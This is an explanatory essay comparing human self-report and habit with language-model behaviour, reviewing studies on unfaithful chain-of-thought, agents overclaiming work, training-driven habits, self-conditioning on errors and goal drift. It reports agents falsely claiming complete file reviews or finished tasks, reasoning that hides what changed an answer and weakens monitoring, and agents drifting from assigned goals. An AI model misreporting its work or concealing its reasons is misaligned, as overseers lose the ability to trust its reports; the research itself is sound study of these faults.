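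In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a well-known example in which shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, instead of observing the actual one. Critics reply that position may have affected how the stockings seemed to shoppers. If the last pair a shopper handled did feel softest, "it felt softer" is a real but incomplete explanation.

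People will explain choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to hand them the photo they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons, and some mentioned a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

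Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied Nisbett and Wilson's logic to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Reasoning that does is called faithful in this respect. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

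Young repeated the experiment in March 2026 with 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more:

| What the hint claimed about the answer | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
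|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was correct | 53.9% |
| The question's data listed it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from Anthropic's experiment. In Chua and Evans (2025), *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, the rate for R1 is 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that doesn't reason first. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, the model may have changed since, and Young's judging was probably more generous. A second way of judging the same answers raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

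Some of the reasoning that didn't mention the hint may also have been accurate. Young asked each question once without the hint and once with it, and a model's answer can change between runs by chance. A model may therefore have switched to the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint.

These results don't show that models explain themselves better than the stocking shoppers did, because a sentence about a Stanford professor is much easier to notice than a position on a table. Young also tested a hint closer to the stockings by moving the target answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison, partly because the scoring relied on words about the hint and there were none to find. The hint about an earlier conversation resembles the swapped photographs, since the model reads that it made a choice it may never have made. Models acknowledged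 this hint least often in their reasoning.

Users often see only the final answer, which reveals even less. Young used a rougher keyword count and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so it may have left out its reasons simply because it was following instructions.

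Unfaithful reasoning also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory yes-or-no questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for the model's answer.

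A model's written reasoning can fail to show when it made a decision, as well as why. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about which way to move in a small maze, and measured which of four directions it would choose at that point. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify where the model committed to a direction in the text. Its preference had nearly always settled before that point, by a median of 523 tokens.

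The reasoning still affected the choice. At the start, the model gave an average probability of 35% to the direction it would eventually take, and its preference changed six times on average before it settled. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's choice tended to follow the inserted text. The reasoning therefore included text that influenced the decision, followed by a long stretch written after the model had in effect decided. These results come from one small model in one maze. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its much larger GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring the model.

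### Reporting work that didn't happen

Most users read the agent's final message about what it did, not its plan or reasoning. Some of the agents that did office jobs in 2025 delivered invented figures without saying so, and newer agents also claim to have done work they haven't.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct measurement of how agents' reports compare with what they did. Twelve models reviewed collections of files, for example to look for security faults in a billing service or check mathematical proofs. Each collection fit in the model's context, and the researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. They then used the log to check which files the agent had seen. A file counted as seen if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

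Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap. These are the results for five of the models, with 100 runs each:

| Model | Saw every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
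| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users at least knew about the gap.

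The researchers designed these reviews to be demanding, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore don't describe office work in general. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary use, at least for programming. It examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

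Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". In another, an agent said that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10. Agents misreported their own actions in only 13 of the claims, for example by saying they had made a change they hadn't. The sample contains only errors that users noticed, though, and a user is more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that an agent skipped a file.

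The two studies therefore measure rather different faults. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened contradicts the record in its own context, while one that claims its repair works may just be wrong, as human programmers often are. Both faults give the user false assurance. Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further messages from the user and nearly six minutes of the agent's time.

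Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, all nine of the unsupported final reports claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the actual state of the system they worked in. On tasks in a set of simulated personal apps, agents designed to signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of the cases where they failed. This figure is a share of failures, so it can be high even when few claims of success are false. An agent that always claims success would score 100% even if it failed only one task in a thousand.

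Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task. Claiming to have read 50 files takes a model much less work than reading them, and a grader that sees only the final report can't tell the difference. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3 and tried to correct them by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review or didn't say it was incomplete in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The study didn't test whether training was the cause.

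People sign for work they haven't done, too. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, describes officers who certified training that their soldiers hadn't completed. One count found 297 days of mandatory training for a year with 256 days available, so officers could not have honestly reported full compliance. In anonymous surveys, some auditors admit to marking audit steps as complete without doing them, which auditors call premature sign-off.

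Both the agents and the officers could easily report that work was complete, and the people who received the reports rarely checked them. But the officers had more work than they could possibly do, while the agents could have opened every file. Nobody has given human reviewers the same files and recorded what they read, so it's unclear whether people would make fewer false claims than the agents did.

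### What a log can settle

Such an experiment would be difficult with people, because few workplaces record every page an employee looks at, whereas an agent's scaffold can record every file the agent opens. Zhang and colleagues are right that this makes agents easier to audit, and a log can prove that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read.

Logs are less conclusive about results. Yang and colleagues couldn't settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records didn't show what state the work had been in. A log may show that a command ran but not what it did to a remote server, or that a page entered the agent's context but not whether it affected what the agent did next.

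A log isn't enough to determine why an agent did something. It may include the agent's written reasoning, but the same network produced that reasoning, and the experiments with hints show that it can leave out what changed the answer. Chen and Young could detect the omissions only because they had also asked each question without the hint.

A developer can do the same with an agent's log. Suppose an agent bought a phone marked "sponsored" and wrote that it chose the phone for its battery. The developer could restart the agent from the same context 50 times with the label and 50 times without it. If the agent bought that phone in 40 of the runs with the label and 20 of the runs without it, the label influenced its choices, even if the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't repeat a choice this way with a shopper, who would remember the stockings from the first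 time.

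## Habits learned in the past: human routine and model training

A choice that someone repeats often enough in the same place can become a habit, which takes little thought. Running an agent does not change its network, but what the network learned in training can make it treat a new case like an old one.

### How long a habit takes

*Simplicity versus adaptability*, an article from the Okinawan research institute OIST, gives the example of someone who has just moved house and absent-mindedly drives to the old address after work. The driver has taken that route from work so many times that leaving work now triggers it, even though they no longer want to go there.

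To see how such routines develop, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to pick a healthy behaviour and do it every day for 84 days after the same cue. Some ate fruit with lunch, and others ran for 15 minutes before dinner. They also rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave an automaticity score from 0 to 42. The researchers fitted each person's scores with the curve

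*y* = *a* − *b* exp(−*cx*),

where *x* is the day, *a* is the level at which the score stops rising, *b* is the distance from the starting score to that level, and *c* is the speed of the rise. With the median values (*a* = 35, *b* = 30 and *c* = 0.042), the score climbs from 5 to about 15 in the first ten days but gains less than a point between days 60 and 70. It reaches 95% of its final level after about 68 days.

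People took a median of 66 days to reach 95%, and popular advice often repeats this figure as the time it takes to form a habit. The median covers only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, because the curve didn't fit the others well. The 39 people's times ranged from 18 to 254 days. The study lasted 84 days, so longer times are projections, including those for at least a quarter of the 39. Missing a single day hardly mattered, lowering the next score by 0.29 points on average.

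These scores are people's own ratings of how automatic their behaviour felt. Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) instead used records of gym visits and of handwashing by hospital staff. They found that handwashing habits typically formed in weeks and gym habits in months, so a single figure would not describe all habits well.

### When the reward loses its value

A person who eats fruit with lunch every day may do so out of habit or because they like fruit. Psychologists tell the two apart by making the result of a behaviour less attractive and checking whether the behaviour continues, a method called outcome devaluation.

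In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty, people pressed buttons to earn chocolates or corn chips. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing at about the same rate.

Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) later ran a similar comparison in four laboratories and found no overall effect of extra training. A few days in a laboratory may be too short to form a habit, given that Lally's volunteers usually needed weeks. The evidence is clearer for older habits. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave people fresh or week-old popcorn in a cinema, and those who usually ate popcorn at films ate about as much of the stale kind as of the fresh. In a meeting room, they ate less of the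 stale popcorn, so the cinema setting had apparently triggered the eating.

### What training leaves behind

A model acquires its tendencies when developers adjust its weights. In simplified form, one step of training on an example is

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* ∇ log π(*a* | *c*),

where *θ* stands for the weights, *a* is the output that the example gives for context *c*, and *η* is a small step size. The gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that raises the probability of *a* fastest. Repeating the example raises the probability further, but by less each time as it approaches 1, much as Lally's curve flattens.

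A model uses the same weights in every context, so the training step also tends to raise the probability of *a* in contexts that resemble *c*. This helps the model answer questions it has never seen, but it can also lead the model to give the answer to a famous riddle when a question only looks like that riddle.

Developers don't train a model while it is working as an agent, so giving the same answer to a million customers doesn't make the model any more likely to give it to the next one. Tendencies such as agents' preference for writing programs change only when a developer trains the model further, or when saved instructions or stored memories change the context.

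### Familiar puzzles with new answers

An altered puzzle is roughly equivalent to the stale popcorn, because the wording is still familiar but the usual answer no longer works. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colours by 0 or 3. For two colours to reach zero together, their starting numbers would have to differ by a multiple of 3, and none do. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon.

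The researchers also retold the easy version of 64 of the puzzles with a different story. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version as a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
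| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this test did better with the new stories, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording probably caused some of the errors. It can't explain all of them, since even the best model got a fifth of the new stories wrong. Two language models drafted these stories, which may have made them easier for other models to follow.

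Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, provide the human comparison that this test lacks. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is called Friday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models and 100 people answered both kinds:

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
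|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had nearly always treated it as a trick question. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

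The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, whereas most of the riddles were probably in the models' training data. Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also give the horse's name out of habit. It is also reasonable to assume that a riddle has a trick, because most do. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this assumption could be statistically sensible but reply that the models still didn't check whether a trick was needed.

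None of the nine models used extended reasoning, which may have affected the results. In the experiment by Malek and colleagues, reasoning models generally did better on the easy versions. But in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), subtle changes to school-level problems often cut scores by more than half, and long reasoning didn't seem to help. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven models solved 25 well-known logic puzzles almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

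### Instructions that go against training

Models also learn usual ways of answering during training, such as giving a tidy list of correct points. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang of the five-part model) contains 1,012 instructions that go against such conventions. One asks for ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks ten easy questions and tells the model to get only five right.

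In English, o3 scored highest, at 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4% overall and zero on the deliberately wrong answers. Reasoning usually helped. The large Qwen3 model, for example, scored 54.2% with it and 40.3% without.

The exception was a set of flawed questions. One multiple-choice question asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days if one makes 36 a day and the other makes 40. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516 to 1,519. A good response would point out that none of them is correct. The Qwen3 model did well on only 5.9% of these flawed questions with reasoning, compared with 34.8% without it. Perhaps its training rewarded it for always picking an option, though the researchers didn't test this.

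*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia", but some of the instructions are hard in themselves. One requires three sentences with exactly one, two and three typos, respectively. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the failure comes from habit and how much from difficulty.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

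Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked seven open models a similar question and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. The models' preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both trips. Needing the car made driving more likely, but six of the seven models recommended it only once the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The models seem to have applied a general link between short distances and walking.

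The researchers found that models can ignore practical constraints, but can also take a more laborious option when no constraint requires it. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the constraint, such as replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp.

| | Chose the laborious option when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
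| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models made the second mistake more often than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but some of its correct answers there may come from a general preference for the cautious option. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as people at telling the two cases apart, and the other nine models were worse. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

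DeepSeek V4 Pro did far worse in another test. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that combined distracting numbers with an impossible premise, such as filling up an electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and refused to plan around it 54.8% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 14.4% of the time. The models had to raise the problem themselves, whereas the paired scenarios listed the right answer as one of two options. Wu and colleagues also selected requests that a model had got wrong, so the rates are much lower than an ordinary user would see. Models that had gone along with a request often answered correctly when asked about the relevant fact without the original task.

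Standing instructions can change a model's answer without any training. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short template for reasoning about the car-wash question, and the model recommended driving in all 100 trials. With the same template inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with the other. The test covered only one question and one model, but it suggests that a company could weaken a useful routine by adding unrelated instructions.

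### A gambler who keeps playing

Instructions can also keep affecting an agent's decisions despite the evidence it sees. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a simulated slot machine for up to 50 rounds as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich persona stopped after 1.1 rounds on average, the middle-income one after 7.8 and the poor one after 37.4.

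Each round, the model also rated its risk from 0 to 100. The poor persona's ratings averaged 63 and were almost uncorrelated with the round number (0.032). The model gave a machine that paid out half the time a fairness rating of 60 out of 100, only slightly higher than the 54 it gave one that paid out 35% of the time. Dubedy concludes that the model hardly learns from its results.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The prompt told the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks, so much of the difference in playing time comes from following those instructions. The near-zero correlation also combines data from three kinds of machine, so if ratings rose on one and fell on another, the two trends could cancel out.

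Doubt about the machine was often reasonable, too. After ten rounds, the expected number of wins is 5 on the fair machine and 3.5 on the other, a gap smaller than the usual variation from luck. After 50 rounds, the expected wins are 25 and 17.5, which gives a careful player good reason to suspect the worse machine. The experiment covers one 2025 model. Because its personas come from the prompt, the results are better evidence of how strongly an instruction influences the model than of anything fixed in its weights.

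### Routines stored in memory

Many scaffolds now let agents save notes from one job and load them into the context of later ones. Suppose a supplier's website rejects an agent's login, so the agent orders by email and saves the note "order from this supplier by email". The agent will probably keep emailing orders after the website works again, because nothing in its context shows that the reason for the note no longer applies. This resembles a human habit that continues after the reason for it has gone, except that it formed after one occasion and anyone can delete the note.

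Some agents save records of whole jobs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new job. If an agent retrieves three examples and it sent its first three orders by email, every example will show an email, and the agent will send the fourth order by email too. Repetition makes further repetition more likely, as it does in people, although the model's weights stay the same.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output often closely resembled the stored output. Errors in the stored records could therefore carry over into later work. Saving only records that someone has checked would reduce this risk, but a record that was correct at the time can still be a bad example later.

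### When the model changes

A company that wants its staff to drop an old routine has to wait for each person to adjust, and Lally's results suggest that some will take many times longer than others. If the company switches to a new model, every copy of its agent changes on the same day. The change may be an improvement, as it was on the altered riddles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops in accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest.

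A new version can also improve unevenly. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8% of the traps that involved an unsuitable tool, up from 36.9% for GPT-5.4. On traps about timing or the limits of the human body, it improved by only one percentage point. Some changes, like Gemini 2.5 Flash's switch to the top row of the shopping page, are neither better nor worse.

Saved notes and instructions usually stay in place when the model changes. A note that corrected a fault in the old model may make the new one overcorrect, so a company would have to test the new model both with and without the saved notes.

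### Whether to call it habit

It is fair to call it habit when a model answers a changed riddle with the old answer. A familiar cue produces a response that was right in the past, even when it no longer fits. Yet in the five-part model, such consistency is an advantage of agents.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to what people and models know. The cinema-goers could taste that the popcorn was stale, but a model that names the cowboy's horse may not have noticed that the day had changed. Cases where models knew the relevant fact but didn't use it are closer to human habit.

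Habits also save people effort, so a driver can think about dinner on the way home. A model, however, uses about as much computation on a familiar token as on a new one.

Calling an agent's tendency a "habit" is most misleading about how to correct it. An employee who hears the same correction every day will probably change, but an agent given that correction in a hundred separate conversations will start the next one with the same tendency unless someone saves the correction or the developer trains the model on it.

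## Persistence of a course of action within a task

Within a single conversation, a correction lasts because it stays in the agent's context, and the agent's mistakes stay there too. Suppose an agent is copying suppliers' addresses into a spreadsheet and takes several from an out-of-date directory. Those entries are now part of the text that the model continues. The model was trained to continue text as similar text usually continues, and a column of entries from one directory usually continues with another from the same directory.

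An agent's earlier actions in a task therefore affect its later ones, although its weights never change. Unlike a tendency fixed by training, this persistence starts afresh with each task, and the agent can settle on a different course in another run.

### How errors add up

The simplest model of a long task ignores this effect. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this calculation round. With an accuracy of *p* per step, the number of steps an agent can complete with probability *s* is about

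*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

Now suppose that the chance of an error starts at 1% per step and rises by one percentage point with every error the agent makes. One plus the expected number of errors then grows by 1% at each step, so the expected number after *t* steps is 1.01ᵗ − 1.

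| Steps | Chance of no errors | Expected errors at a constant 1% | Expected errors if each adds a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 3 | 18.8 |

The chance of no errors is the same in both cases, because the feedback begins only after the first mistake. A test that records only whether the whole job was correct would therefore not detect the effect, even though whoever repairs the job would have six times as many errors to find after 300 steps.

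### A running total

Sinha and colleagues looked for this feedback with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model correctly added the right number to its previous total, even if that previous total was wrong.

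Most of the smaller models tested, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having gotten every total right. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have given about the same chance at turn 15.

This decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. These were all correct in one version, while a chosen share were wrong in the others. The researchers then compared the models' accuracy at turn 100.

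Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors inserted into the history rose. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, and if anything the effect grew with model size. A possible reason is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples in the prompt. This usually helps, but here the examples included mistakes.

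Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 reasoning models, whose accuracy at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern and more inclined to get the answer right. They also suggest that each turn may have been more independent of the last because the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. A conversational model asked to write out its steps still became less accurate as the errors increased.

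Limiting Gemma 3 12B to its most recent turns also helped it keep going for longer, and it did better the fewer turns it could see. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs. But an agent booking a trip can't safely forget the traveller's dates after ten steps.

When told to check their previous total before each turn, the Gemma models did better at first but used up their context sooner and then did much worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved with the same instruction, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

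Adding up numbers for a hundred turns is not much like office work, so the researchers also read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that something similar to self-conditioning had occurred in about 20% of the failures on general assistant questions, 33% in a simulated shop and 48% on household errands in a text world. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a failed search may simply have no better idea, rather than being influenced by the first search.

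### One wrong number

An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger one record at a time and number its answers. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number on one earlier answer by ten in each of 20 runs. In every run, the model kept counting from the wrong number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later.

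When the correct count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable when Serval tested it in a harder version of the task, where a block of irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs. After one reminder, five of those 15 runs never recovered, four recovered but later went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed correct to the end. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge.

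The instructions required the model to count on from the last number, so its behaviour wasn't foolish. A clerk who misnumbers one receipt may misnumber all the receipts after it, although a clerk might notice that the numbers had jumped by eleven. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count, and many real tasks have no such program.

### Practice and tiredness

Sinha and colleagues contrast self-conditioning with the way people typically improve with practice. No people did the running-total task, so this contrast rests on what psychologists know about practice in general. In a wide range of tasks, people get faster with repetition, but the gains shrink as they continue to practice. People also tend to slow down after they notice a mistake, although this doesn't reliably make the next response more accurate.

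People can get worse at monotonous work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a pointer move round a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A hundred additions in a row might bore people as well as give them practice, so it's unclear whether their accuracy would rise or fall. A tired person can recover with a break, but a pause doesn't help an agent whose context still contains the same errors.

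### Drifting from a goal

An agent can continue a whole strategy just as it can continue a count. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models could buy and sell shares each quarter and had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies they invested in.

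In one experiment, researchers told agents either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 quarters, the agents received emails and news articles that pressed them to pursue the other goal, without ever ordering them to. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget put into companies that suited the assigned goal fell compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, gave a score of 0.2. Agents with plain instructions to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Much more forceful instructions, which named one goal and told the agent to ignore the other completely, greatly reduced the drift.

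In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profits as a means to an end, recognise when it had met a financial target, and then switch to reducing emissions. Agents drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 quarters. Across the models, agents drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones, which resembles the omission bias that people show in moral dilemmas.

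In these failures the agents kept doing the same thing, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for them. Repeating its earlier decisions could keep an agent on course when it faced only pressure, but took it off course after the switch.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their original instructions were too far back in the text. They replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift scores were much lower, so distance explains little of the effect. Next they restored the original messages to the agent but replaced all of its responses with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of random responses, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected.

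This points to pattern-matching as the main cause, but the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive", partly because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test with random text also measures something slightly different from drift. An agent that copies gibberish makes no valid trades, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal.

At the end of runs that combined the switch with pressure, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. Models that had drifted more named a wrong or mixed goal more often. Questionnaires about values predicted models' choices much less well, possibly because they were given in a separate context, while the question about goals came after the agent's own trades.

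### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026) put newer models in charge of the same fund and forcefully instructed them to maximise profits. After 30 quarters of pressure, none had drifted beyond minor fluctuations. The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more quarters.

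Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and generally made it worse. Reasoning models resisted it better, but the Claude and Gemini reasoning models often identified the right goal and then failed to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned the fund to its goal.

In the harder handover, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then carried on for ten more. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters. The others usually invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. GPT-5.1 was the only consistent exception across the handovers.

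A model's own history can have a similar effect. In a further test, each model ran the fund for profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then changed its standing instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude was much better at switching, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. The researchers did not announce the change in the conversation, so the agent's earlier trades contradicted its instructions for no visible reason. An employee in that position would probably ask which goal was right.

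The contrast between fresh and inherited runs is less general than it might seem. The first handover used a single GPT-4o mini run, and the newer models' results varied considerably between attempts. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini, for instance, managed the inherited fund correctly only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares already held. In a simulated emergency room, where agents sorted a queue of patients, most models recovered fully after a handover. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than rearranging a portfolio.

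### Judging one's own search

A single past action may be enough to influence an agent. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026; not the Zhang of the five-part model), a study of research agents, tested whether a model judges search results differently when the context presents the search as the model's own.

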